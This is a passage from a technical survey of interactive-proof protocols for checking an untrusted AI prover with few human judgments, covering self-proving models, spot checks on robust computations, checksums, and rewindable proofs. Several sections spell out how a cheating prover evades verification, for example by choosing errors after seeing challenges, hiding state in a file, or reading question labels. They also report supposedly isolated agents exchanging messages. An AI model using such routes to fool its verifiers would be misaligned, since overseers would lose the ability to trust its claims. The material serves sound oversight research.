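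They tested this with the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 210 and 45 it is 15, and the model can prove this by sending the multipliers −1 and 5, because

−1 × 210 + 5 × 45 = 15.

The verifier checks this sum and that 15 divides both numbers. No other answer can pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 30 fails because it doesn't divide 45. The number 5 divides both numbers but fails the sum check, because every sum of multiples of 210 and 45 is a multiple of 15.

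This proof consists of one message, and the verifier asks no questions. The theory covers any number of rounds, but the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to answer a series of random questions.

Amit and colleagues used two main training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates the prover's side of conversations that the verifier accepted. In their Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model learns only from its own accepted conversations. A model that never convinces the verifier therefore has nothing to learn from in RLVF, but Transcript Learning can first train it to succeed some of the time.

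The queries in the transcripts must follow the verifier's distribution, and the model must not see a query before it has answered the earlier ones. If an efficient honest prover exists, as in GKR, the designers can run it to collect transcripts. Otherwise they may be able to work backwards, choosing a proof first and building a problem to fit it. But a model trained on such problems may learn patterns in how they were generated instead of the task.

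A third method, annotated Transcript Learning, also trains the prover on intermediate steps of the calculation. Software removes these steps before the proof reaches the verifier. The table shows results for a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
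| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

RLVF took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for each of the transcript methods. It also started from a weaker model than the one in the second row. (The paper's text puts that starting point at 40% and a figure caption at 48%, and the text gives the final result as 79.3%.)

After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers, and about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. With annotations, it rejected 4%, of which about 65% were correct. The models trained with annotations also proved answers that needed more steps than the annotations had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps.

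Longer protocols may be harder to learn. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning succeeds with a number of examples proportional to the square of the number of tokens the prover sends. If the prover sends ten times as many tokens, learning the protocol could therefore take a hundred times as many examples. The proof assumes that the optimization problem is smooth and has no misleading local peaks, an assumption that real neural networks don't generally satisfy.

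Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of RLVF. But the rewards in this training need not come from a verifier with proven soundness, and without one, acceptance doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

Each self-proving model in the paper handles a single task, and someone must first write a sound verifier for that task. For greatest common divisors, the verifier takes a few lines of code. Hammond and Adam-Day chose learned verifiers to cover tasks that nobody can specify formally, such as deciding whether a program matches a description in ordinary English.

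## One prover and a few human judgments: commit first, sample last

For many tasks, someone can write down the procedure, but some of its steps need human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model such a task as a plan in ordinary language that includes questions for a person. Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi asked in *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) whether a single untrusted prover can show that it carried out the plan correctly when the verifier can obtain only a few of the human judgments.

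One of their examples is a long legal contract written by a language model, in which a lawyer would have to check every passage. The lawyer's judgment is the oracle.

The verifier knows the procedure and its input but is too weak to run the procedure itself. The prover claims that the procedure accepts when given the oracle's true answers. An honest prover must be able to do its part in polynomial time. The verifier should run in time roughly proportional to the length of the input and make far fewer oracle calls than the procedure does.

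### Why sum-check can't ask a person

A theorem about proofs relativizes if it remains true when the prover, the verifier and the computation can all consult the same oracle, whatever it is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, because sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating the formula at random field values, such as 7 and 10. If part of the formula is "the lawyer approves passage x", the lawyer can answer for any real passage, but passages are numbered in binary, so none has the digits 7 and 10. There is a polynomial that matches all the lawyer's answers, but its value at a random point depends on every one of them, which is about a million judgments if passage numbers have 20 binary digits.

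The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) draws a general rule from this. In its *Debate Sequence*, a series of posts on training honest AI systems, the team argues that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because developers can put questions to people but can't rewrite people as polynomials. The team offers this as a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply when a program can do all the checking, as with greatest common divisors. It is also only a minimum requirement, since a protocol can relativize and still need a prover with unlimited computing power.

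Debate does relativize, and according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a suitable debate needs only a constant number of human judgments, however many the computation uses. But debate requires a truthful debater, an assumption Chen, Kalai and Xi wanted to avoid.

### One changed answer can be enough

No protocol with a single prover can do the same for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied computations that consult an oracle with random answers. They found that, for any time limit t, some computations require the verifier to make a number of oracle calls proportional to t. Adding rounds or limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help.

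To see the difficulty, suppose a program asks an oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and accepts if the number of yeses is even. The oracle's answers are random and the true number of yeses is odd, so the program should reject. A cheating prover picks one question at random, claims the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves honestly. It then sends exactly what an honest prover would send if that one answer were different. A verifier that asks the oracle 100 of the questions has only a 1% chance of checking the altered answer. If it misses that answer, it has to accept, or it would also reject honest provers. Limiting the cheating prover's computing power doesn't help, because cheating takes hardly any extra work.

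Barbara and colleagues prove a similar limit for claims that a solution exists. In the hardest cases, the length of the prover's messages must grow in proportion to t, even if the verifier can make many oracle calls.

These results leave room for protocols that work only for certain computations or certain oracles. Chen, Kalai and Xi found protocols of both kinds.

### Spot checks on a robust computation

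A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover can then make the output false only by giving many false answers, which random checks can find.

Suppose a program asks a translator about each of the 2,000 sentences in a translated manual, and accepts the manual if at least 1,800 are acceptable. If only 1,700 are, a prover has to falsify at least 100 answers, or 5%, to make the program accept. A random check misses the false answers with probability at most 95%, so t independent checks all miss them with probability at most

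(1 − ε)ᵗ.

At ε = 5%, 59 checks bring this probability below 5%, and 270 bring it below one in a million. These numbers would be the same for a manual of two million sentences. But if a single false answer among 2,000 could change the output, the verifier would need 5,990 checks to get below 5%, so it would be better to ask all 2,000 questions.

The formula holds only if the prover has fixed all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the prover send all 2,000 answers first. A computer runs the rest of the program using these answers, and the verifier then draws 59 sentences at random and asks the translator about those. This saves 97% of the translator's work. Chen, Kalai and Xi designed their protocols for verifiers with too little computing power to rerun the program or read the whole list of answers.

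### Questions that don't depend on earlier answers

To avoid reading the whole list, the protocol uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries. Because it reads so few, its guarantee is weaker: it is guaranteed to reject with high probability only if the list is far from every list that satisfies the claim. This is enough for a robust computation, because if the prover's claim is false, the true list of questions and answers is far from every list that leads to "accept".

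If all the questions follow directly from the input, as in the translation example, the protocol has three steps.

1. The prover and verifier run the proof of proximity for the claim that the list leads to "accept". At the end, the verifier says which entries it needs to read.
2. The prover sends those questions and answers. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.
3. The prover uses GKR, the interactive proof for layered circuits, to show that these are the questions the program would ask.

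The prover doesn't have to commit to the list, because the input and the oracle already determine it. If the prover changes an entry that the verifier reads, the prover fails the second or third step with high probability.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions and uses the answers to choose 1,000 follow-up questions. GKR can't check the follow-up questions because the calculation that produces them contains oracle calls.

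Chen, Kalai and Xi first consider adding a second proof of proximity. The prover would use it to show that it sent the right follow-up questions, given the first-stage answers. The verifier would then check some of those answers too.

This fails because a proof of proximity tolerates a few errors. It shows only that some list close to the true first-stage answers leads to those follow-up questions. Although the program's final output is robust, its choice of follow-up questions may not be, and changing one first-stage answer could change every follow-up question.

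The prover can therefore wait until the verifier has requested its follow-up entries, then choose first-stage errors that those entries won't reveal. It can change ten of the 1,000 first answers in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, each of which could lead to different follow-up questions. Suppose that each set of changes would require the prover to falsify 5% of the follow-up answers, at scattered positions. The 59 entries the verifier has already requested would miss all the false answers about 5% of the time, so the prover can expect to find a set of changes that works after about 20 attempts. Even if the verifier then checks 59 random first-stage answers, it misses all ten changes 55% of the time.

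### Checksums as commitments

To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each stage's list at the very start. A checksum is a set of numbers calculated from the list. Two different lists can have the same checksum, but not if both are close to the same true list.

For example, the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 add up to 3. If we multiply each answer by its position before adding, we get 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Changing the second answer to 1 and the fourth to 0 leaves the plain sum at 3 but lowers the weighted sum to 6. Changing any one or two entries always changes at least one of the sums. Two different lists that each differ from the true one in at most one place differ from each other in at most two, so they can't match on both sums.

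To allow for k errors instead of one, the prover needs 2k sums, and the additional sums use higher powers of the position as weights. The arithmetic is done in a finite field with at least as many elements as the list has entries. Chen, Kalai and Xi build their checksums from Reed–Solomon codes, which use the same idea to correct errors in stored or transmitted data.

The full protocol for two stages goes as follows.

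1. The prover sends a checksum for each list.
2. A proof of proximity shows that the two lists lead to "accept" and match their checksums. At the end, the verifier picks entries from both lists, the prover sends them, and the verifier checks the answers with the oracle.
3. A second proof of proximity shows that the follow-up questions among those entries come from a first-stage list that matches its checksum. The verifier again picks entries at the end and checks their answers.
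4. GKR shows that the first-stage questions the verifier has seen are correct.

The input and the oracle determine the true first-stage list, and at most one list close to it matches the checksum, so the prover has chosen its first-stage errors before it sees any challenge. Those errors determine the follow-up questions, and again at most one list close to the true follow-up answers matches the second checksum. The prover can still falsify a few answers, but it can't move the errors away from the entries the verifier picks. If the errors in both stages together stay within the fraction ε, robustness guarantees that the output is correct. Further stages work the same way, each with its own checksum and proof of proximity.

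A checksum works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, unlike a cryptographic hash. Such a prover can find other lists with the same checksum, but they are far from the true list, so the verifier rejects them when it checks the proofs of proximity.

But the checksums can be long. For a million oracle calls at ε = 5%, they must allow for 50,000 errors, which takes 100,000 numbers per stage. A computation that is 5%-robust is also 0.1%-robust, so the verifier can run the protocol with ε = 0.1% and shorten the checksums to 2,000 numbers per stage. The verifier then needs 50 times as many human judgments, because that number is proportional to 1/ε.

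### Fewer rounds and fewer oracle calls

With cryptography, the protocol needs only a constant number of rounds. The prover sends a short hash of all its questions and answers, then uses a protocol by Joe Kilian to show that it knows a list that has this hash and leads to "accept", not just that such a list exists. The verifier picks random entries for the prover to reveal and checks their answers with the oracle. One hash fixes the answers for every stage, so the parties don't need a chain of proofs.

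The verifier checks 2/ε entries, or 40 at ε = 5%, and a false claim passes with probability at most 13%. The theorem guarantees only an error below 1/2, but its proof shows that checking more entries reduces the error further. As in the earlier example with a hashed list of a million answers, the verifier must receive the hash before it reveals the positions.

The fourth protocol requires the oracle's answers to be the values of a low-degree polynomial over a large field, but it doesn't need robustness. Barbara and colleagues point out that their method for proving impossibility doesn't seem to work for such oracles. As in sum-check, two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere, so a prover can't change one answer and keep all the others.

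1. The prover finds a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the questions, and a polynomial F that gives the oracle's answer to G(z) at every point z. It commits to both.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to show that the program accepts with these questions and answers.
3. The verifier picks a random point u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u).
4. The verifier asks the oracle about G(u) and accepts if the answer is F(u).

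With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, a false F agrees with the true answers at no more than 100 million points. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a random u is one of those points with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the overhead of reducing the error. D is the number of layers in the circuit that represents the program, d is the number of stages of questions, and n is the length of the input.

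| Protocol | Requirement | Rounds | Oracle calls | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions independent of earlier answers | ε-robust computation | D | 1/ε | statistical |
| Questions in d stages, with checksums | ε-robust computation | d · D | d/ε | statistical |
| Questions in any order, with a hash | ε-robust computation | constant | 1/ε | computational |
| One random point | low-degree oracle | log n | 1 | computational |

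For a program with 1,000 layers and ten stages, the checksum protocol takes at least on the order of 10,000 rounds. Software can handle these rounds, because the verifier needs a person only for the oracle calls. Guan and colleagues, who also assume robustness, designed a faster protocol that returns the prover to saved states.

The last protocol doesn't suit human judgment, because a person could almost never understand the question G(u). It suits a database better, since any table can be turned into a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point depends on the whole table, so someone the verifier trusts has to calculate it.

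### Hidden positions for a verifier that isn't there

All four protocols need a live verifier. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) replaces the exchange of messages with a short proof that the prover updates after each step. An AI system that works with a user over a long period could keep such a proof of everything it has done so far.

Without an exchange, the verifier can't pick positions after the prover commits, so a setup procedure picks them beforehand and builds them into the public parameters in a form the prover can't read. The verifier uses a secret key to recover the chosen questions and answers from the proof, then checks them with the oracle. A prover that learned the key would know which answers it could safely falsify. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that each hidden check multiplies the chance that a false claim is accepted by at most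 about 1 − ε, the same factor as an ordinary spot check. Their proof assumes that a standard lattice problem is very hard to solve.

At setup, nobody knows how many questions the program will ask. If the limit is a million and the program asks 1,000, a position drawn from the full range has only a 0.1% chance of falling among those 1,000 questions. The setup therefore hides separate positions for ranges of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the verifier uses the range that fits the number of questions asked.

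Because the key is secret, outsiders can't check the proof. Goldwasser and Kalai show that robustness alone isn't enough to remove this limitation if the verifier flips no coins, has short public parameters and makes few oracle calls. Suppose a program reports the majority of 10,000 answers, and the verifier reads 100 of them, all yes. Anyone can run the verifier to find out which 100 it reads. If the other 9,900 answers were no, it would still read 100 yeses and accept the false claim that the majority is yes. That claim would be robustly false, since about 49% of the answers would have to change to make it true.

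Updating a proof after each step also requires more robustness. Many false answers may leave the final majority unchanged, but each one changes the running count of yeses, so a proof that certifies the exact count after each step loses its guarantee.

### Which computations are robust?

Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment because people make mistakes, and an output that a few mistakes could overturn would be unreliable anyway. They suggest making a task robust by adding redundancy, either by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

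Their own contract example isn't robust, however, because every passage has to be correct. If one passage in 2,000 is wrong, a prover only has to falsify one answer, and 59 checks will miss it 97% of the time. Asking five people about each passage protects against occasional human errors, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. The prover then needs three false answers out of 10,000, which is 0.03% of the total instead of 0.05%. Redundancy provides robustness only if the answers that decide the outcome are a substantial share of all the answers. If the decisive question is known in advance, the verifier can simply ask it.

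The same problem arises when a report on a company's legal compliance depends on a single email. Questions about overall quality are more suitable, but they need a margin. If 1,799 sentences are acceptable, one false answer is enough to get the translated manual accepted. The program would have to require 1,900 acceptable sentences for 59 checks to ensure, with an error probability below 5%, that an accepted manual has more than 1,800. A similar guarantee that fewer than 5% of the passages are wrong would be little use for a contract.

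A mistaken assumption of robustness is also more dangerous than the corresponding mistake in debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a comparable stability condition, but its protocol returns no answer if that condition fails. In a single-prover protocol, the verifier may accept a false claim if the computation isn't robust, and nothing in the exchange would reveal this, so someone has to establish robustness beforehand.

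For tasks that depend on a single judgment, Goldwasser and Kalai suggest having the oracle digitally sign each answer. The prover then proves that every answer it used has a valid signature. It would have to forge a signature to change even one answer, so the computation doesn't need to be robust. Anyone can check the proof without consulting the oracle again.

This suits databases and online services, but a human expert would have to answer and sign every question the program asks. With spot checks, a model can predict most of the expert's answers, but it must be very accurate. A model that is right 98% of the time would have only a 30% chance of passing 59 checks.

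Chen, Kalai and Xi did not test their protocols in practice, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust. Their verifier also needs a description of the procedure the prover should follow, so the protocols don't cover tasks that nobody knows how to do.

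## Returning the prover to a saved state: rewindable interactive proofs

To make spot checks work, the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* commit the prover to its answers with checksums, which take many rounds, or with a hash, which protects only against provers with limited computing power. A verifier that controls the prover's machine needs neither, because it can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask the next question. The model then answers each question with no memory of the others. Guan and colleagues defined this kind of protocol in October 2026 and called it a rewindable interactive proof.

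Suppose a prover claims that it can colour each corner of a triangle red or blue so that joined corners always differ. This is impossible, because at least two of the three corners must share a colour. The verifier picks a random side and asks for the colours of its two ends. If the verifier asks both questions in one conversation, the prover can always pass by answering red for the first corner and blue for the second.

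Now the verifier saves the prover's state before asking anything. It asks about one end of the side, restores the state and asks about the other end. In the saved state, the prover has exactly one answer for each corner, so its answers form a colouring of the triangle. At least one of the three sides has matching ends, so checking a random side exposes the prover with probability at least 1/3. Repeating the check 35 times, with a new random side each time, brings the soundness error below one in a million.

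For a triangle, the verifier could also ask about all three corners from the same state and be certain of catching the prover. Random choice is useful when there are too many answers to collect.

### The prover as a fixed function

Formally, the prover is a function P that takes the claim and the list of the verifier's messages so far and returns the next reply. In an ordinary conversation, the list only grows, so a verifier that asks about corner 1 and then corner 2 learns P(1) and P(1, 2). A rewinding verifier can evaluate P on any list, so it can learn P(1) and P(2) instead. For the prover that always says red first, P(1) and P(2) are both red and P(1, 2) is blue, so the rewinding verifier sees two reds and rejects.

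Soundness must hold for every function P, however hard it is to compute, so the guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power. But it doesn't cover a prover whose reply depends on something other than the list of messages, such as a note that wasn't erased when the prover was restored. Guan and colleagues point out that this makes the guarantee weaker than that of an ordinary interactive proof.

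Restoring the prover's state determines its answer to each question, but the answers can still be inconsistent with each other. In the earlier example with a matrix C too large to send, the prover answered a question about Cr honestly and then made up the single entry the verifier needed. It could do the same from a saved state, because telling the truth about products and lying about entries is a fixed rule. The verifier needs to ask questions whose answers it can compare, like those about the two ends of a side.

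### Long proofs that the verifier barely reads

A single flaw is hard to find in a large object. A ring of 1,001 corners can't be coloured with two colours so that all neighbours differ, but a prover can colour it so that only one pair of neighbours matches. The verifier would have to test about 694 random pairs of neighbours for an even chance of finding the matching pair.

Interactive oracle proofs deal with this by making the prover spread its work over a longer, redundant string. Two groups introduced them in 2016. In each round, the prover sends a long string, and the verifier reads a few positions and sends a random challenge. The verifier may also read more positions of earlier strings. Woodcock and colleagues describe the idea as a mixture of an interactive proof and a probabilistically checkable proof, which is a single long text from which the verifier reads only a few symbols.

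The redundancy comes from an error-correcting code. For example, the prover can take a record of 1,000 numbers, find the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through them, and list its values at 4,000 points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 999 points, so the encodings of two different records differ in more than three quarters of their positions. To change one number in the record, the prover therefore has to change most of the encoded string or send a string that isn't a valid encoding of any record. The protocol tests for both by checking a few random positions.

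Sending such strings would take far too long, so most deployed systems have the prover commit to each string with a hash and reveal only the requested positions. They usually derive the challenges from hashes too.

### Asking for one position at a time

Guan and colleagues use saved states instead of hashes to turn an interactive oracle proof into a conversation.

1. The prover works out its first string but doesn't send it. The verifier saves the prover's state.
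2. The verifier asks for the symbol at one position, then restores the state. It does this for each position it wants to read.
3. From the saved state, the verifier sends its next challenge. The prover works out its second string, and the verifier saves the new state.
4. They continue in this way, and the verifier finally accepts or rejects as it would have in the original protocol.

After the fifth challenge, the verifier can still read another symbol of the first string by returning the prover to the first saved state. The prover then answers as if it had never received the later challenges.

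The conversion doesn't increase the soundness error. For any cheating prover, we can list the reply it would give to each possible position from a given saved state. This list is a string that depends only on the challenges sent before the save. A cheating prover in the original protocol could have sent the same string, so the verifier is no more likely to accept in the converted protocol than in the original.

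The prover never has to write out the whole string. Its state determines the symbol at every position, so it can compute each one when the verifier asks for it. A prover that commits with a hash must compute every symbol, because the hash covers all of them. Computing symbols on demand can also save memory. If a program runs for a long time but needs little memory, the prover can rerun it in each round instead of storing a record of every step, but it must then repeat the program's oracle calls each time.

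### Checking a plan that needs human judgment

The main theorem addresses the same problem as *How to Avoid Debate*. The prover wants to prove what an ε-robust program outputs. Such a program gives the same result even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

1. The prover writes down an answer for every oracle call, runs the program with these answers and encodes the complete record of the run.
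2. An interactive oracle proof shows that the string is close to the encoding of a record in which every step is correct, given those answers, and the output is the one claimed.
3. The verifier picks oracle calls at random. With the prover's help, it recovers the question and answer for each from the encoded record, and then puts the questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is false, the random picks will probably include a wrong answer, as in the earlier spot checks. The record also contains any follow-up questions that the program chose based on earlier answers. A single encoding therefore fixes every stage, so the prover can't adjust its early errors after seeing which later entries the verifier requests.

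In the proof of the theorem, the verifier picks (ln 6)/ε calls, which is 36 at ε = 5%. It may accept a string that isn't close to any valid record (probability at most 1/12), recover a wrong entry (at most 1/12), or miss all the false answers with its picks (at most 1/6), so the total error is at most 1/3. Thirteen runs, each starting from the prover's original state, reduce the error to less than one in a million.

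The table compares this protocol with the previous paper's two protocols for follow-up questions. The oracle call counts omit constants and logarithmic factors. D is the number of layers in the program's circuit, and d is the number of stages of questions.

| | Checksums | Hash | Saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | d · D | constant | logarithm of the program's size |
| Oracle calls by the verifier | d/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |
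| Honest prover's work | polynomial | polynomial | proportional to the program's size |
| Sound against | every prover | provers with limited computing power | every prover that the verifier can restore |

Saved states also shorten the messages. In the statistically sound protocol from *How to Avoid Debate*, the total message length grows with the number of layers and with the number of false answers the program can tolerate, even when the questions don't depend on earlier answers. With saved states, the total grows in proportion to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

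Before the first check, the verifier has to read the whole program and store a summary of it, because changing one step could change the output. This takes nearly as long as running the program, not counting the oracle calls, so it is worthwhile only if the verifier will check the same program on many inputs. A verifier can skip this step if the program has a short description, for instance because it repeats the same block many times. The theorem also requires each question to the oracle to be very short compared with the whole computation.

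### Two provers in separate rooms

A verifier can get the same effect without saved states by questioning two provers that can't communicate. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced this model in *Multi-prover interactive proofs* to build zero-knowledge proofs without relying on one-way functions. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare the provers to two robbery suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. They prove that isolated provers can establish exactly the same claims as a single prover whose possible answers are all fixed before the questioning begins, as a restored prover's are.

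Two provers are harder to catch cheating than one restored prover, because they may hold different colourings. If the verifier of the triangle asks only about the two ends of a side, the provers can always pass by having one say red every time and the other blue. The verifier must therefore sometimes ask both about the same corner, to check that they agree. In *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010), the provers receive the same corner half the time and neighbouring corners otherwise. Every strategy fails on at least one of the six equally likely pairs of questions, so the provers pass with probability at most 5/6, compared with 2/3 for a restored prover. To bring the error below one in a million, the verifier needs 76 repetitions with two provers and 35 with a restored one.

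Isolated provers that share entangled quantum particles can do better still. By the formula of Cleve and colleagues, they pass a round of the triangle game with probability 93%, which raises the number of repetitions to 200. Preventing communication between provers therefore guarantees the 5/6 limit only if they have no quantum hardware.

In their appendix, Guan and colleagues show how to convert a proof with isolated provers into one with a restored prover, which can play the part of any number of isolated provers with no loss of soundness. Each question has a label showing which prover should answer, and the verifier includes only that prover's earlier questions in the list.

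The conversion in the other direction is expensive. One prover answers all q of the verifier's questions in a single conversation. The verifier then picks one of them at random, asks the second prover for its answer and rejects if the two differ. A lie that depends on the order of the questions might affect only one answer, so the second prover exposes it with probability only 1/q. If the original error is s, the new one is at most

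1 − (1 − s)/q.

For s = 1/3 and 100 questions, this is about 99.3%. The verifier would need about 2,070 repetitions to get it below one in a million, compared with 13 for the restored prover.

Restored provers can establish the same claims as isolated provers, so they can prove any claim in NEXP when no oracle is involved. Debate can do the same if it allows cross-examination of an earlier copy. Restored provers also share the limits of isolated provers. Fortnow and colleagues constructed an oracle for which isolated provers can't always prove claims of the form "the oracle answers yes to every question of this length". The number of such questions grows exponentially with their length, and the verifier can't ask enough of them to notice a single no. A claim that every passage in a contract is acceptable has the same form, so restoring the prover doesn't remove the need for robustness.

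### Which orders still matter

Within one saved state, the order of questions makes no difference. The verifier can ask about corners 1 and 2 in either order, use one answer to choose the next question, or ask another question days later. A restored prover also can't compare two batches of questions to find the inputs that appear in both, which was the danger in reusing hidden labels.

Repeated runs don't affect one another either. The verifier returns the prover to its original state before each run, so the prover sees the questions of only one run at a time, and the error falls from s to sᵏ over k runs. Fortnow and colleagues had earlier announced two theorems that wrongly assumed parallel runs with isolated provers were also independent, and they withdrew the claims when they found the mistake.

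The verifier still has to save the prover's state before the prover learns what it will be asked. Otherwise, a prover that hears the test concerns corners 1 and 2 can settle on red for one and blue for the other. The verifier may choose the side before saving, as long as nothing in the saved state reveals the choice.

The challenges must also keep their order between the strings. If a sum-check prover learns the first challenge too early and chooses a false polynomial to fit it, returning the prover to a state saved just after that choice won't help, because that state already contains the false polynomial. The verifier would have to return the prover to a state from before the leak and draw a new challenge.

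### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues measured the resources their protocol needs on a task adapted from the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues. The oracle is a neural network that, like the judge in that experiment, identifies a digit from six pixels. The program queries the network on many sets of six pixels from a given image and reports whether the network identifies a certain digit in more than half of them.

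For each image, the researchers calculated the program's exact robustness by finding how many answers would have to change before the result could change for any of the ten digits. They used the first 50 test images for which the program accepted the correct digit and had a robustness of at least 1/8 when it asked 256 questions. They then increased the number of questions in steps up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and ran the protocol once per image at each size, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The two largest sizes used 49 and 47 images because a few images didn't have enough different sets of six pixels.

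The table gives medians. Times for the verifier and prover are multiples of the time it takes to run the program directly.

| Oracle calls in the program | Oracle calls by the verifier | Direct run | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 × | 4,809 × |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46.2 × | 117 × |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 × | 60.9 × |
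| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.83 milliseconds | 0.39 × | 59.2 × |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 × | 58.8 × |

Across all sizes, the verifier's median number of oracle calls stayed between 74 and 80, because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier became faster than a direct run at about seven million calls. At the largest size, it took about 1.9 milliseconds, and the prover took 0.9 seconds.

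The timings are a poor guide to how long the protocol would take if a person gave the answers, because the researchers had computed the network's answers in advance and each oracle call only looked one up in a table. The number of calls is more useful. If a person needed ten seconds per answer, 67 million answers would take 21 years without a break, while 80 would take 13 minutes. But an honest prover would still have to supply all 67 million answers, and since it couldn't ask the person for them, it would have to predict nearly all of them correctly.

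The task also didn't need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority itself by querying the network on about as many random sets of pixels as it used in the protocol. A prover becomes useful when the program does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later queries, and the test programs did neither. The researchers picked images that met the robustness condition, so the experiment doesn't show how often realistic tasks would meet it.

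In this implementation, the verifier's time grows with the square root of the size of the computation, which is faster than in the theorem. The verifier could skip reading the program at the start because each level of a majority count consists of identical blocks. A less regular program would require that step.

### The comparison with Flock

Guan and colleagues compared their approach with Flock, an existing system that Benedikt Bünz, Ron Rothblum and William Wang published in 2026. Flock proves that a prover has correctly computed large batches of hashes with BLAKE3, a common hash function, and this computation involves no oracle. Flock starts from an interactive oracle proof, commits to the proof's strings by hashing them and produces a compact published proof. Guan and colleagues kept the same interactive oracle proof but replaced the commitments with saved states.

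Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. For the largest batch, about a million BLAKE3 steps, it took 10.6 seconds, while Flock's took 19.8.

Part of this gain comes from skipping the hashing and calculating only the requested parts of each string. The rest comes from a lower security target. Hashed challenges let a prover retry in private, so Flock is designed to make attacks take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A restored prover gets one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, and the researchers considered an error of about 2⁻⁴² small enough, which let them use smaller numbers throughout. They don't report how much each change contributed.

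A stranger can check a Flock proof years later, whereas a rewinding check convinces only someone who controlled the prover's machine or trusts the person who did. But the rewinding version is sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Its exact error figure depends on an assumption about how the errors of the individual tests combine.

In both experiments, the prover was an ordinary program, not a language model. A language model would be unlikely to compute error-correcting codes in its own text, so it would need a separate program to do so, and the verifier would have to save and restore the state of both.

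### What the snapshot has to contain

The soundness guarantee fails if a cheating prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, as Guan and colleagues emphasize. In the triangle example, the prover needs to store only one bit, which it can do by creating an empty file when it answers its first question. After the verifier restores the model, the prover finds the file, which marks this as the second question, and answers blue. A database entry, a cached web page or a message to another program would also work. The snapshot must cover everything the prover can write to and later read, which is easiest if the whole system runs in a virtual machine without a network connection.

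Even if the prover can't write anything, a clock or the questions themselves can reveal the order of the questions. Suppose the verifier's software labels its messages "question 1 of 2" and "question 2 of 2". The prover can then follow a fixed rule, answering red to anything marked 1 and blue to anything marked 2, and restoring its state doesn't change that rule. Time stamps and session numbers could have the same effect. The verifier therefore has to send each question in a form that doesn't depend on what else it has asked.

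The snapshot must also include the state of the prover's random number generator. If the generator runs outside the snapshot, it advances with each draw, and a prover that can recognize the generator's position in the sequence can use that position as a counter.

Random choices can also cause an honest prover to fail. A square has two valid colourings, one the reverse of the other. A model that picks between them only after it receives the question may use one colouring for the first corner and the other for its neighbour. If it picks at random each time, it fails half the tests of a true claim. Restoring the random seed may not prevent this, because a language model can choose differently when the question changes. The model should write down its colouring before the verifier saves the state.

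To save time, a verifier can load the same snapshot on several machines and ask all the questions at once. The copies may share any plan made before the save, since the definition already allows for every fixed rule. They must not communicate afterwards, or one could say red and tell another to say blue. This isolation can fail in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages. Asking a single copy the questions in sequence, with a full restore each time, takes longer but avoids this risk because no other copy is running.

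A prover can also retain information from earlier checks through training. If developers use the result of each check to update the model's weights, the next version may have learned which questions the verifier tends to ask, and restoring a state saved after the update won't erase that.

Guan and colleagues don't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, but a real model has to copy its state each time. The weights don't change during a check, so one copy is enough. The working memory that a language model builds up as it reads does change, and it grows with the length of the text. The verifier in their protocol restores the prover before every question about a string, so a model that has read hundreds of pages of company records would need to reload that memory for each symbol the verifier asks about.

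## How many checks a fallible reviewer should make

Most of the protocols so far assume that the verifier carries out its checks correctly, but a human reviewer can misread a record and gets tired after enough questions. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out how many checks such a reviewer has to make before accepting a model's claim, and whether the reviewer can manage that many.

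Their main example is a conference schedule. A model proposes one and claims that it contains no conflicts.

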